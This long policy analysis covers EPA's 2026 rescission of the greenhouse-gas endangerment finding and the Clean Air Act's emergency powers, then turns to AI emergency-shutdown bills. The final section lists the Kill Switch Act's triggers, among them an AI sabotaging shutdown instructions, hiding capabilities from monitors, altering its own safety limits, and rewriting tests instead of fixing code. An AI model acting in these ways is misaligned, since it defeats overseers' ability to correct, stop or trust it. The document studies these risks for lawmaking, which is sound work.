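EPA kept its 2009 finding on greenhouse gases for 16 years, and in 2010 and 2022 it denied petitions to reconsider it. On January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump directed the agency to report on whether the finding was lawful and still applicable. A month later, Administrator Lee Zeldin recommended that EPA reconsider the finding, and on July 29 he signed a proposal to rescind it. EPA then held four days of hearings and received about 572,000 written comments.

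Zeldin announced the final decision alongside the President on February 12, 2026, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026). EPA published the rule, *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), in the Federal Register on February 18 (91 Fed. Reg. 7686), and it took effect on April 20. EPA removed the greenhouse-gas limits for every model year since 2012 but kept its limits on other exhaust pollutants.

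Section 202(a)(1) of the Clean Air Act does not mention withdrawing a finding. EPA relied on the general principle that an agency may reconsider its decisions unless Congress has provided otherwise. Some commenters cited *NRDC v. Regan* (2023), in which the D.C. Circuit stopped EPA from withdrawing a decision to regulate a drinking-water contaminant. EPA replied that the drinking-water law requires it to propose a regulation within 24 months of such a decision, and that section 202(a)(1) has no comparable sequence. This distinction is convincing, and the serious disputes concern EPA's reasons for the rescission.

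### The scientific argument that EPA dropped

The 2025 proposal also attacked the science. EPA suggested that even if it had authority over greenhouse gases, the Administrator would now judge the evidence differently, because many of the forecasts behind the 2009 finding had been too pessimistic. It drew on a report by the Climate Working Group, five outside scientists the Department of Energy had recruited to criticize the conventional account of climate change.

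Two environmental groups sued over how the department had set up and used the working group. On January 30, 2026, a federal court declared that the working group had violated the legal requirements for open meetings, open records and fair balance, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program.

The final rule came out two weeks later without the scientific argument. EPA said it was not relying on the group's report for any purpose, partly because of concerns commenters had raised. It added that the Administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the 2009 analysis, but that EPA could not resolve scientific questions under a provision that gave it no authority over the subject.

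EPA rescinded the finding on legal grounds, without concluding that greenhouse gases are harmless. It thus avoided having judges compare such a conclusion with the scientific record. Many commenters argued that assessments since 2009 had strengthened the case for danger.

In 2009, courts followed the *Chevron* doctrine and accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that a statute has a "single, best meaning", fixed when Congress enacted it, which judges must find for themselves. EPA argues that its 2009 finding relied on the earlier approach, because the agency had treated gaps in the statute as permission to fill them.

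*Loper Bright* helps EPA less than this suggests, because under it courts defer to neither the agency's new reading nor its old one. It also does little to weaken *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the 2007 decision that greenhouse gases are air pollutants, because the Court in that case did not defer to EPA and rejected its reading as contrary to the statute's unambiguous text.

### Whether only local and regional pollution counts

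In its main legal argument, EPA now reads "air pollution" to mean pollution that harms people or their surroundings through local or regional exposure. The Act does not define that term, though it does define "air pollutant", and *Massachusetts* interpreted that definition. On EPA's reading, carbon dioxide is an air pollutant, but its effect on the global climate is not air pollution under section 202(a)(1).

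EPA points out that Congress wrote the provision in the 1960s and 1970s, when legislators were worried about smog and toxic fumes in cities. The pollutants that section 202 names, such as carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides, cause harm where people breathe them or where they form smog or acid rain. Before the 2009 finding, EPA used the provision in at least 15 final rules, always for pollution of this kind. When Congress wanted to protect the ozone layer, a global concern, it added a separate part to the Act in 1990.

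EPA also relies on *Utility Air Regulatory Group v. EPA* (2014), in which the Supreme Court held that a substance can meet the Act's general definition of an air pollutant without being one for every program in the Act. This holding supports EPA's claim that it must still examine the wording of section 202(a)(1).

The Act's text is a problem for EPA because the endangerment test does not contain the words "local" or "regional", and the Act's definition of "welfare" includes effects on weather and climate. EPA responds that a 1970 dictionary defined climate as the "prevailing weather in a particular region", but that definition does not exclude warming, which changes the prevailing weather in particular regions. EPA's distinction between direct and indirect harm is also hard to apply. EPA accepts that nitrogen oxides count, even though they affect people's lungs indirectly, by reacting with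 other chemicals in sunlight to form ozone that drifts on the wind.

*Massachusetts* is another obstacle. The Court wrote that EPA "has the statutory authority to regulate the emission of such gases" from new vehicles. EPA correctly replies that the Court did not decide whether the gases met the endangerment test, but the Court sent the case back for EPA to decide that. If harm through the global climate could never count as air pollution, EPA would have had almost nothing to decide.

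### How long a causal chain can be

In 2009 EPA made separate findings on danger and contribution. It now argues that the statute requires a single causal chain, in which emissions from new vehicles contribute to the danger itself.

EPA identifies several mismatches between the two findings. The danger came from gases accumulated in the atmosphere from sources worldwide, but EPA measured the contribution as a share of one year's emissions. It used emissions from all vehicles on American roads, although section 202 covers only new ones. It also counted six gases as the pollution, although vehicles emitted only four of them.

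The objection about new vehicles has some merit, because one year's new cars emit much less than the whole fleet. But limits on new cars gradually reach the whole fleet as they replace older ones, which EPA says generally takes more than 20 years.

EPA also argues that the causal chain from exhaust to harm is too long. Exhaust adds to greenhouse gases worldwide, the gases raise temperatures, higher temperatures change the weather and the sea, and those changes hurt people. Courts deciding liability for an injury apply the principle of proximate cause, which excludes causes too remote from the harm. EPA finds this principle in the 1977 wording because a dictionary of the period defined "foreseeable" as "such as may reasonably be anticipated".

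Congress chose the 1977 wording to make precautionary action easier. EPA accepts that the wording allows regulation of uncertain harms but argues that Congress still limited how many steps could separate an emission from an injury. Yet a harm can be many steps away and still be foreseeable. The text requires that an emission contribute to "air pollution" and that this pollution be reasonably expected to endanger the public, which is close to the two-part structure EPA used in 2009.

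The single-chain reading would also be close to the argument lead manufacturers made and lost in *Ethyl*, that each source should be judged in isolation. EPA accepts that pollution may come from several kinds of source, but it would require each kind to contribute enough on its own to affect the danger.

EPA also objects to the procedure it used in 2009, when it issued the findings without standards. It now says that the two must come in the same rule, because when Congress wants an agency to proceed in steps, it usually says so explicitly. Even if EPA is right, this would show only that it used the wrong procedure.

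### Whether vehicle standards would achieve anything

EPA also argues that limiting greenhouse gases from vehicles is futile. It used a climate model and a sea-level model to estimate the effect of ending all greenhouse-gas exhaust emissions from American road vehicles, including those already in use. It then halved the result as a rough estimate of what its standards might achieve.

| EPA's central estimates | By 2050 | By 2100 |
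|---|---|---|
| Further warming after 2027 | 0.53°C | 1.28°C |
| Warming avoided with no vehicle emissions | 0.013°C | 0.037°C |
| Warming avoided with half the reduction | 0.007°C | 0.019°C |
| Further sea-level rise after 2027 | 12.4 cm | 69.5 cm |
| Rise avoided with no vehicle emissions | 0.09 cm | 1.4 cm |
| Rise avoided with half the reduction | 0.05 cm | 0.7 cm |

Ending all these emissions would therefore avoid about 3 percent of the further warming by 2100 (0.037 / 1.28) and 2 percent of the further sea-level rise (1.4 / 69.5). EPA considers this trivial, noting that the warming avoided is less than the margin of error, about 0.05°C, in measuring the average global temperature in a given year. Courts usually presume that Congress did not mean a general law to cover trivial matters, and EPA concludes that emissions with so small an effect do not "contribute" to the danger.

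The estimates are useful, and commenters who ran their own models got similar results. The inference from them is weaker, because a temperature difference too small to detect in a single year could still hurt people. EPA calls temperature and sea level "imperfect proxies" for harm to health and welfare, and it did not estimate the harm itself.

A small percentage of warming can also cause a large amount of harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the further warming would cause 100,000 deaths and that deaths rise in proportion to temperature. Avoiding 3 percent of the warming would then prevent 3,000 deaths. Under *Ethyl*, danger depends on both the probability and the severity of harm, but a test based only on a source's percentage share leaves out severity.

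EPA cites *Ethyl* to support its position. In a footnote to the rescission, it notes that the D.C. Circuit had approved a rule on a significant, easily reduced source of lead, and infers that regulation must be capable of making a material difference. But in the *Ethyl* footnote that EPA had cited in 2009, the court treated the effectiveness of controls as a question about the remedy. EPA's new argument would make effectiveness part of the finding.

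EPA also argues that it must consider cost when deciding whether to make an endangerment finding. In *Michigan v. EPA* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that EPA had to consider cost before deciding that it was "appropriate" to regulate hazardous pollution from power plants. EPA now treats this as a general rule for agencies unless Congress says otherwise. It also reasons that a finding forces it to issue standards, and section 202(a)(2) requires it to consider the cost of complying with them.

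The challengers have the better argument on the text. The word "appropriate" lets an agency consider everything relevant, and the endangerment test contains no such word. Congress mentioned cost in the next paragraph, which covers how much time manufacturers should get to comply. The D.C. Circuit read the provisions this way in 2012.

EPA also argues that, even if the finding survives, the standards should be repealed as futile because they impose trillions of dollars in costs for a trivial benefit. But the statute provides that EPA "shall" set standards once it finds a danger, so high costs and small benefits would more naturally justify weaker standards than none. EPA also said that it did not rely on its own cost-benefit study for any part of the decision, which makes its claim about costs harder for a court to review.

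### Whether Congress gave clear authority

Finally, EPA argues that Congress never gave it the clear authorization that the major questions doctrine requires. It relies mostly on two earlier climate cases.

In *Utility Air Regulatory Group*, the Supreme Court rejected EPA's conclusion that its vehicle standards automatically extended permit requirements for greenhouse gases to factories and other buildings. The Court called this an "enormous and transformative expansion" of the agency's power, but it let EPA limit greenhouse gases at plants that already needed permits for other pollutants. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court struck down limits that would have shifted electricity generation away from coal, holding that such a decision needed more than a merely plausible basis in the statute's text.

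EPA says the vehicle program has the same defect. The agency had warned in 2008 that regulating greenhouse gases under the Act could "touch every household in the land". The next year, Congress considered a climate bill that would have required EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from vehicles. The House passed it 219 to 212, but the Senate never voted on it. EPA issued its finding in December 2009. By 2024, its standards were so strict that, according to EPA, many manufacturers could realistically meet them only by selling more electric vehicles.

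Opponents reply that the Supreme Court rejected a similar objection in *Massachusetts* when it distinguished the tobacco case, an early source of the doctrine. EPA now says the Court was not applying the doctrine and did not foresee a forced move to electric vehicles.

That objection is stronger against the 2024 standards than against the finding. Limiting vehicle emissions is the basic task that section 202 gives EPA, whereas the power-plant rule in *West Virginia* reorganized an industry. EPA could have replaced the 2024 standards with milder ones and kept the finding. Some commenters who accepted the major questions argument wanted EPA to apply it only to the standards.

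The congressional history is inconclusive. Congress repeatedly declined to give EPA explicit authority over greenhouse gases from vehicles, but it left section 202 unchanged for almost 19 years after *Massachusetts*. In June 2025, it voided federal waivers that had let California enforce its own greenhouse-gas and zero-emission rules for vehicles. Both sides can cite this action, which shows that Congress can reverse climate policy when it wants to.

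Supporters of the rescission are most persuasive when they consider the finding and its consequences together. In 2009 EPA chose the six gases using criteria it had devised itself, left open the option of adding others, and declined to consider cost or effectiveness at that stage. When it later set the standards, it counted tons of emissions avoided but, by its own account, never properly examined whether the program would protect anyone from the dangers it had found.

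The EPA justified regulating a small share of a global problem by saying that every country and every source had to "do their part". That position is reasonable, but it is a judgment about international cooperation and the future of a major industry. Supporters of the rescission can fairly ask why an agency should make that judgment under a sentence Congress first wrote in 1965 to deal with smog, when elected legislators had just failed to agree on the same policy.

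EPA also argues that the 2009 reasoning has no limit. Vehicles emit water vapor, which also warms the climate, so EPA says the same logic could require it to regulate water vapor. This example is less convincing, because a court would still ask whether EPA had a rational basis for calling water vapor a danger, and the agency declined to include it in 2009. The broader complaint about limits is a strong argument for Congress to revisit the statute. To succeed as an interpretation of the current text, it has to overcome the definition of welfare, which includes climate, and the command that EPA "shall" regulate.

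### Why the choice of ground matters later

If EPA had rescinded the greenhouse-gas finding because it judged the scientific evidence too weak, a later Administrator could have reviewed the evidence and made a new finding. Courts would have checked only whether the new finding had a rational basis.

A new administration would find it harder to undo a court ruling on the statute's single best meaning. Under *Chevron*, it could often choose a different reasonable reading of ambiguous text. After *Loper Bright*, if a court accepts that "air pollution" excludes global climate change, EPA cannot adopt another reading, however strong the evidence of danger becomes. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program points out that such a ruling would prevent future administrations from regulating greenhouse gases under the Act.

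EPA says that each of its legal grounds is enough by itself, but they would restrict later administrations to different degrees.

| If a court accepted only this ground | What a later administration could do |
|---|---|
| The evidence of danger is too weak (dropped from the final rule) | Make a new finding on better evidence |
| Findings and standards must come together | Issue both in one rule |
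| Vehicle standards would achieve too little | Try to show that they would have a material effect |
| "Air pollution" means local or regional exposure | Ask Congress to change the Act |
| Congress gave no clear authority | Ask Congress to change the Act |

EPA's interpretation does not bind later administrations unless a court adopts it. Until then, a new administration could withdraw the rescission and argue that the 2009 reading was the best one. The strategy is also risky for EPA, because if the courts hold that the Act covers greenhouse gases, later administrations that oppose regulation will have to argue about the science instead of claiming that they lack authority.

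The legal approach also made the rescission more abrupt. Commenters estimated that companies had invested $211 billion since 2007 in electric vehicles and other ways of complying, and some asked EPA to phase the rules out gradually. EPA answered that an agency without authority over greenhouse gases has no discretion to do so. It added that nothing prevented companies from continuing with their plans.

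On September 14, 2026, EPA repealed the carbon standards it had issued for power plants in 2024 and proposed to remove all their remaining greenhouse-gas standards (Jones 2026, *EPA Power Repeal Draws New Court Challenges*). In the proposal, EPA claims that section 111, the provision on factories and power plants, does not authorize any such standards.

Industry may dislike some of the consequences. The Harvard program notes that a narrow reading of the Act could allow people to sue companies for nuisance over their emissions, and that states might replace the federal rules with their own.

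### The challenge in the D.C. Circuit

Public health groups and other nonprofits challenged the rescission on the day EPA published it. Eighteen young people filed a separate case the same day, citing constitutional rights and religious freedom as well as the Clean Air Act. An electric-vehicle trade association followed two days later. On March 19, 24 states and about a dozen cities and counties filed another case, also called *Massachusetts v. EPA*.

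Besides making arguments about the statute, the challengers object to EPA's procedure. In April, states and nonprofit groups asked EPA to reconsider the rescission because the agency had relied on technical analyses it carried out after public comment closed. Environmental and public health groups sued over the process in June (Chemnick, 2026, *EPA faces lawsuit over endangerment repeal process*).

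On July 29, many of the challengers asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the main litigation for 30 days. Their motion, quoted at length in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), argues that EPA based its proposed futility argument on the working group's report, then replaced the report with new modeling whose methods and data it did not disclose. Menton, a blogger who supports the rescission, considers the complaint trivial and the motion a delaying tactic.

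The complaint resembles Judge Wilkey's objection to late studies in *Ethyl*. Under the 1977 test, challengers would have to show that the error probably made a significant difference to the rule. That will be difficult if a court accepts one of EPA's purely legal grounds. It would be easier if the court rejects those grounds and leaves only EPA's futility argument, because the new modeling is the main evidence for that argument.

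The case has moved slowly. On April 22, the court set deadlines for motions but declined to schedule the main written arguments until it had resolved those motions, according to Menton's *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (2026). Some challengers then asked the court to suspend the rescission while the case continued. By mid-August the court had not decided the outstanding motions or scheduled the main arguments, according to Watts Up With That?'s *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Both accounts are sympathetic to EPA. The case was still pending in mid-November.

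Menton worries that the Supreme Court will not finish its review before the next presidential term begins in January 2029, which would let a new administration reverse the rescission first. The law firm Davis Polk also expects the case to reach the Supreme Court. None of the five Justices in the *Massachusetts* majority is still on the Court.

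## Emergency orders under environmental law

Endangerment findings are slow to make and withdraw, but Congress has also given EPA powers to stop a polluter within days. Four of these powers share the trigger "imminent and substantial endangerment", and they are environmental law's closest equivalent to a power to halt an AI model.

### Four powers with one trigger

The four provisions cover air, drinking water, waste and contaminated sites. RCRA, in the table, is the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act, the main federal law on waste. CERCLA, better known as Superfund, governs the cleanup of sites contaminated with hazardous substances.

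| Provision | Source of the danger | Form of the trigger | What it protects | Role of the states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act, section 303 | A pollution source or combination of sources | "is presenting" | Public health or welfare, or the environment | EPA must consult state and local authorities |
| Safe Drinking Water Act, section 1431 | A contaminant in, or likely to enter, a public water system or underground source of drinking water | "may present" | Human health | EPA may act only if state and local authorities have not acted to protect people |
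| RCRA, section 7003 | The handling, storage, treatment, transport or disposal of waste | "may present" | Health or the environment | EPA must notify the state |
| CERCLA, section 106 | An actual or threatened release of a hazardous substance from a facility | "there may be" | Public health or welfare, or the environment | The government must notify the state before issuing an order |

Under each provision, the government can sue or issue its own order. CERCLA gives the power to the President, who has delegated much of it to EPA.

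Section 303 has the strictest verb, "is presenting." Courts have called "may present" expansive language that lets them remove any risk from toxic waste. EPA argues in its guidance for enforcement staff, *Section 303 of the Clean Air Act* (1999), that "is presenting" means much the same, because Congress did not intend to protect people less from air pollution. It concedes that the phrase might, at most, require the emissions to be under way or reasonably predictable. A company could fairly answer that Congress chose different words on purpose, as Judge Wright reasoned about "endanger" and "adverse effect" in *Ethyl*.

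The role of the states can also affect whether EPA acts in time. Until 1990, EPA could use section 303 only if state and local authorities had failed to act. Congress removed that condition, but the drinking-water provision still has it. EPA issued an emergency order over lead in the tap water of Flint, Michigan, in January 2016. Its inspector general concluded later that year that the agency had known enough to act seven months earlier, but that regional officials had thought the state's measures barred them from doing so.

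Congress strengthened section 303 in stages. The 1970 version only let EPA go to court, though courts could act quickly. On November 18, 1971, a federal judge ordered more than 20 industrial plants to cut back after particulate pollution in Birmingham, Alabama, had averaged 725 micrograms per cubic meter for 48 hours. EPA had not tried to show how much each plant contributed. The weather improved the next day, and the judge lifted the order. In 1977 Congress let EPA issue orders itself, but they lapsed after 24 hours unless the agency sued, according to Adashek's *Legislative History and a Recounting of § 303 Uses*. The 1990 amendments extended the period to 60 days.

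Section 303 applies "notwithstanding any other provision" of the Act, so EPA can use it against a plant that complies with every permit, or to address an unregulated pollutant.

### How courts read the words

Most of the decisions on the phrase concern waste. EPA also applies them to air pollution, relying partly on a 1982 ruling by a federal court in Minnesota that Congress meant the phrase to work similarly in each statute.

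Courts take "endangerment" to mean a threat of harm, following *Ethyl* and *Reserve Mining*. In its 1977 report, the House committee responsible for the Clean Air Act excluded from section 303 insubstantial harms and risks that are "completely speculative in nature."

EPA reads "imminent" to mean that the threat is present now, even if the harm may come much later. This reading draws on *Dague v. City of Burlington* (1991), in which the Second Circuit found an imminent endangerment at a Vermont landfill that was leaking about 10 percent of its contaminated liquid into a cattail marsh. Lead in the surrounding test wells was generally below the drinking-water limit, and nobody had shown any damage to the marsh. But the liquid was toxic to freshwater life, and an expert testified that such a marsh might deteriorate for some time before showing signs of stress.

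The Supreme Court accepted this view of timing in *Meghrig v. KFC Western* (1996), holding that the threat must be present now, even if its effects come later. A restaurant company had removed oil-contaminated soil from its land and later sued the previous owners under RCRA to recover the cost. The Court held that the waste no longer met the test because the company had already cleaned it up.

EPA considers an endangerment "substantial" if there is reasonable cause for concern, and it requires no numerical estimate of the risk. This test comes from *United States v. Conservation Chemical Co.* (1985). In that case, a federal court in Missouri considered the quantity of chemicals at a waste site, how hazardous they were and whether people or wildlife might come into contact with them. In *United States v. Vertac Chemical Corp.* (1980), a federal court in Arkansas found that dioxin met the test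 because it raised a "reasonable medical concern", although its danger to people was not fully proven.

The *Vertac* test is almost the same as the one the Eighth Circuit, whose decisions bind federal courts in Arkansas, had used in *Reserve Mining* for "endangering" alone, so the words "imminent and substantial" added little to the standard. The main authority for giving them more weight is the Seventh Circuit's 1985 decision limiting the Superfund power to emergencies.

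The broad reading of "imminent" suits buried waste because a leak continues until somebody stops it, and by the time the damage is visible it may be too late to recover the chemicals. But the same reading makes "imminent" a weak limit on other activities, since it excludes dangers that are over but covers almost any continuing risk, however slowly the harm may develop.

Numerical thresholds can still make the power more predictable. For several common pollutants, EPA requires state plans to include "alert", "warning" and "emergency" levels, each with its own controls, so that restrictions begin before the air becomes seriously harmful. In the 1990s the agency also considered setting concentrations that would clearly justify using section 303, while remaining free to act below them. With a threshold of that kind, companies know when to expect intervention, and the agency can still act against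 a danger that nobody foresaw.

### Limetree Bay: one order from start to finish

The Limetree Bay refinery is on the south coast of St. Croix, in the US Virgin Islands. It had stopped processing oil in 2012, and on February 1, 2021, an investor announced that production had resumed. EPA's *Clean Air Act Emergency Order* (2021) describes in detail the four serious incidents that followed. All of them involved a 230-foot flare (a stack that burns off excess gas) or the equipment connected to it.

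| Date in 2021 | What happened | Effects nearby |
|---|---|---|
| February 4 | The flare released an oily mist | Oil contaminated at least 70 household cisterns, and 148 roofs and 245 cars needed cleaning |
| April 19–25 | Hydrogen sulfide in the gas entering the flare peaked at 91,649 parts per million, more than 565 times the limit | Three schools and a coronavirus vaccination center closed |
| May 5–7 | Fumes spread west of the refinery during maintenance | Schools closed again, and the governor activated the National Guard |
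| May 12 | Fire engulfed the top of the flare | Oil fell on homes and roads |

**Information received.** EPA had residents' complaints, the results of an April 30 site visit, and Limetree's reports of its own breaches. It had few measurements of what people were breathing. The refinery's previous owner had run five sulfur dioxide monitors near the site, but Limetree had not restarted them. An EPA contractor instead modeled the April releases and estimated that ground-level sulfur dioxide had passed the point at which people with asthma risk constricted airways. If the trigger for an emergency order had required measured exposure, Limetree's failure to run the monitors would have protected it from an order.

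**Consultation.** Officials from the Virgin Islands environmental department joined the site visit, and EPA consulted the department before acting. Under EPA's guidance, consultation is a way to notify local officials and check the facts. It does not give a state or territory a veto.

EPA concluded in a single sentence of a 45-page document that a lawsuit would be too slow. On May 14, two days after the fire, the director of its Caribbean division signed the order under authority delegated by the Administrator. She found that the refinery, "if allowed to continue to operate as it is currently operated", presented an imminent and substantial endangerment.

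Under the order, Limetree had to:

- keep the refinery shut unless EPA allowed it to restart
- propose auditors within 7 days, none of whom had worked for the company in the past three years
- have the audits finished within 42 days
- submit a plan for fixing the problems within 56 days

The auditors could not show Limetree their drafts. They had to send the final report to the company, EPA and the local environmental department at the same time.

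EPA warned that it could impose penalties of up to $48,762 a day for each violation, or ask a court for an injunction and civil or criminal penalties.

**The 60-day limit.** The order was due to lapse on July 13, four days after the deadline for Limetree's plan. EPA might not have finished reviewing the plan by then, and the order did not require Limetree to carry it out. Without a lawsuit, the refinery could have restarted without notifying EPA. The Justice Department gave these reasons for suing in its complaint, *United States of America v. Limetree Bay Refining, LLC* (2021), which it filed on July 12, day 59 of the order. The filing automatically extended the order by 14 days, and a judge could have extended it further.

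Limetree, which no longer planned to restart in the near future, signed an agreement the same day. It promised to remove the danger before any restart and to give 90 days' notice, according to the Justice Department's *United States Files Complaint and Reaches Agreement on Stipulation with Limetree Bay*. It also agreed to install monitors at nine sites before restarting. New owners won the refinery at a bankruptcy auction that December, and the government sent them its own list of conditions for restarting.

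**Court review.** No judge had to decide whether the refinery was dangerous, because Limetree agreed to terms. In its 1999 guidance, EPA took the position that a company cannot challenge a section 303 order until the government tries to enforce it, and that a court would then apply arbitrary-and-capricious review. The limit on early challenges is now doubtful, because in *Sackett v. EPA* (2012) the Supreme Court allowed landowners to challenge a Clean Water Act compliance order before EPA enforced it. EPA also instructs staff in the guidance to let a company comment on an order unless the delay could cause harm, which matters for due process when EPA issues an order without a hearing.

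Limetree is good evidence that the procedure can move quickly once officials decide to use it, but weaker evidence of precaution. EPA acted 99 days after oil first fell on people's homes, and by then residents had gone to the hospital with headaches and nausea. The company had also told EPA on May 13 that it was shutting down voluntarily, so the order mainly kept it from restarting before someone had found out what was wrong.

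### Denka: a cancer risk over 70 years

The government tested the trigger on a much slower danger in Louisiana. Denka Performance Elastomer ran the country's only plant making neoprene, the synthetic rubber in wetsuits, in LaPlace. Production releases chloroprene, which EPA classified as a likely human carcinogen in 2010.

EPA did not issue an order. It had the government sue on February 28, 2023, and the case for calling the emissions an emergency is in the Justice Department's *United States of America v. Denka Performance Elastomer, LLC* (2023). EPA estimated that breathing an average of 0.2 micrograms of chloroprene per cubic meter for 70 years adds 1 in 10,000 to a person's risk of cancer. If the risk rises in proportion to the concentration, then

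*R* = (*C* / 0.2) × (1 / 10,000)

where *R* is the added lifetime risk and *C* is the average concentration. From April 2018 to January 2023, Denka's six monitors recorded averages between 0.41 and 2.89. The highest figure implies a risk of about 1 in 700.

That figure may make the danger to the whole community seem larger than it was. About 16,000 people lived within two and a half miles of the plant. If all of them breathed the average for the six monitors, 1.46 micrograms, for 70 years, the formula would predict about 12 additional cancers, or one every six years. This estimate is rough because people did not live evenly among the monitors and many had breathed higher concentrations in earlier decades.

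Children faced a greater risk because their cells divide faster. EPA calculated that a baby breathing the highest concentrations would use up a lifetime's acceptable risk in about two years. More than 300 children attended an elementary school half a mile from the center of the plant.

The government argued that the danger was imminent because the concentrations causing it were already present, and substantial because of the number and ages of the people exposed, how close they were to the plant, and a risk above 1 in 10,000. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Denka Performance Elastomer, LLC*, Denka replied that its emissions posed a risk of 5 in 10,000 to someone who breathed them continuously for 70 years, and that this was not an imminent and substantial endangerment.

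The government's argument fits the waste decisions well, and EPA's 1999 guidance listed a carcinogen at levels of concern for long-term exposure as an example of an imminent and substantial endangerment. But the guidance also quotes a 1967 House report that described the provision's predecessor as "not intended as a substitute procedure for chronic or generally recurring pollution problems". The benchmark also weakened the argument, because regulators use a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000 when they write ordinary emission standards, and treating a breach of that level as an emergency could turn much routine regulation into emergency action. In addition, EPA had been monitoring the air since 2016, which made it harder to explain why the matter had become urgent in 2023.

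The emergency procedure produced no quick decision. The government asked for a preliminary injunction on March 20, 2023, but the judge deferred the hearing until the trial. According to Denka's law firm, Bracewell (2025), the company's motion to decide the case without a trial forced EPA to postpone the trial planned for March 2024. EPA published stricter emission standards that May, and the lawsuit stalled. In September the government asked the judge to reopen the case, arguing that residents would remain exposed until Denka complied with the new rule.

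The new administration dropped the case on March 7, 2025. The Justice Department said the complaint had alleged only a marginally increased risk after prolonged exposure and had not accused Denka of breaking any air quality standard. It also presented the dismissal as part of President Trump's campaign against diversity programs, because the previous administration had described the suit as advancing environmental justice. The objection about prolonged exposure is a serious legal argument, but the one about air quality standards is weaker because section 303 does not require a violation.

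Three days later, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Dismissal Order U.S. v. Denka Performance Elastomer LLC* (2025) closed the case "without the admission of any issue of fact or law". In two years of litigation, the court never ruled on whether a long-term cancer risk can meet the trigger. Dropping the suit was also far easier than rescinding the greenhouse-gas finding, which required public comment. Under Section 303, EPA "may" sue, and the government can drop a suit without finding that the danger has passed.

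EPA still described the emissions as dangerous. Denka suspended operations in May 2025, for what the agency calls business reasons, and in July 2026 agreed to pay $996,703 over its handling of chloroprene waste. In its settlement announcement, EPA (2026) referred to "excessive and dangerous levels of chloroprene emissions" reaching workers and the community, but still called the legal theory behind the 2023 lawsuit "expansive and improper". EPA's dispute with the previous administration was therefore largely about which legal power to use.

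### How often EPA uses these powers

Adashek found 16 uses of section 303 between 1971 and 2023, about one every three years. The count includes orders and lawsuits, and may be incomplete. Some of the cases were small. In 2014, for example, EPA ordered a frozen-dessert company to remove about 2,000 pounds of ammonia from its freezer system and make repairs.

The government used the waste provision far more often at first. By August 1981, less than five years after Congress passed RCRA, it had filed 59 lawsuits under section 7003 alleging an imminent and substantial endangerment, according to *"Potential For Harm" As The Enforcement Standard For Section 7003* (Trilling, 1981). Trilling had worked on such cases at the Justice Department.

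The difference probably owes much to the ordinary rules EPA had for each kind of pollution. It could deal with most air pollution through permits and emission standards. Its main hazardous-waste regulations took effect only in November 1980 and were designed for active sites, but many of the worst dumps were abandoned, so the government used an emergency power to fill the gap. Officials might use an AI emergency power the same way if Congress passed one before agreeing on ordinary rules for frontier models.

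## The triggers in current AI bills and laws

Members of both parties in Congress have proposed emergency powers over frontier models and ordinary rules for them, but Congress has passed neither. The bills differ most in what triggers the emergency powers. The AI Kill Switch Act would let officials stop a model after certain incidents, while the FRONTIER Act would let them act on a risk alone. California, New York and the European Union already have laws on frontier models, but only the European law lets officials take a model off the market.

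### Where the bills stand

Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on July 23, 2026. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast.

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) the same day with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam was pushing for a committee to take up the bill in September and add language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). On November 19, Trahan's office published an outline of a revised version that would keep state laws that are stricter than the federal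 rules. The sponsors had not released the new text by the end of the month, so the July version is the only full one.

In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills under a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill quickly if nobody objects (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Republican Sen. John Kennedy failed to advance his AI Emergency Button Act (The Express Tribune, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). A Republican objection also stopped a bill by Democrat Mark Warner (Belmore, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, 2026). Senate negotiators had a separate draft that would have given the government power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled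 by September 29 (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026).

Any bill that has not passed by January 3, 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next one. Democrats will have majorities there of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump, who can veto bills, has so far preferred voluntary commitments from the companies. The wording of both House bills may therefore change a good deal before either could become law.

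### The Kill Switch Act: an incident must have occurred

Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security may issue an order after determining that a "covered incident has occurred". The bill lists four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- conduct by the system that its developer or operator did not intend, and that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage
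- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the second event on the list requires injury or damage. The Secretary could order a developer to shut down a model that hides an ability from its monitors, even if the model has hurt nobody. The trigger requires that an event has "occurred", but most of the listed events are warning signs, so the bill is more precautionary than that word suggests.

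The loss-of-control category is very broad. The bill gives examples, such as a system that alters its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorized access to its own weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), but does not limit the category to them. A coding agent that rewrites a test instead of fixing the faulty program is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, and AI agents often do this sort of thing. On a literal reading, the department would have grounds for an order against almost any large developer. The main restraint is that the order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident".

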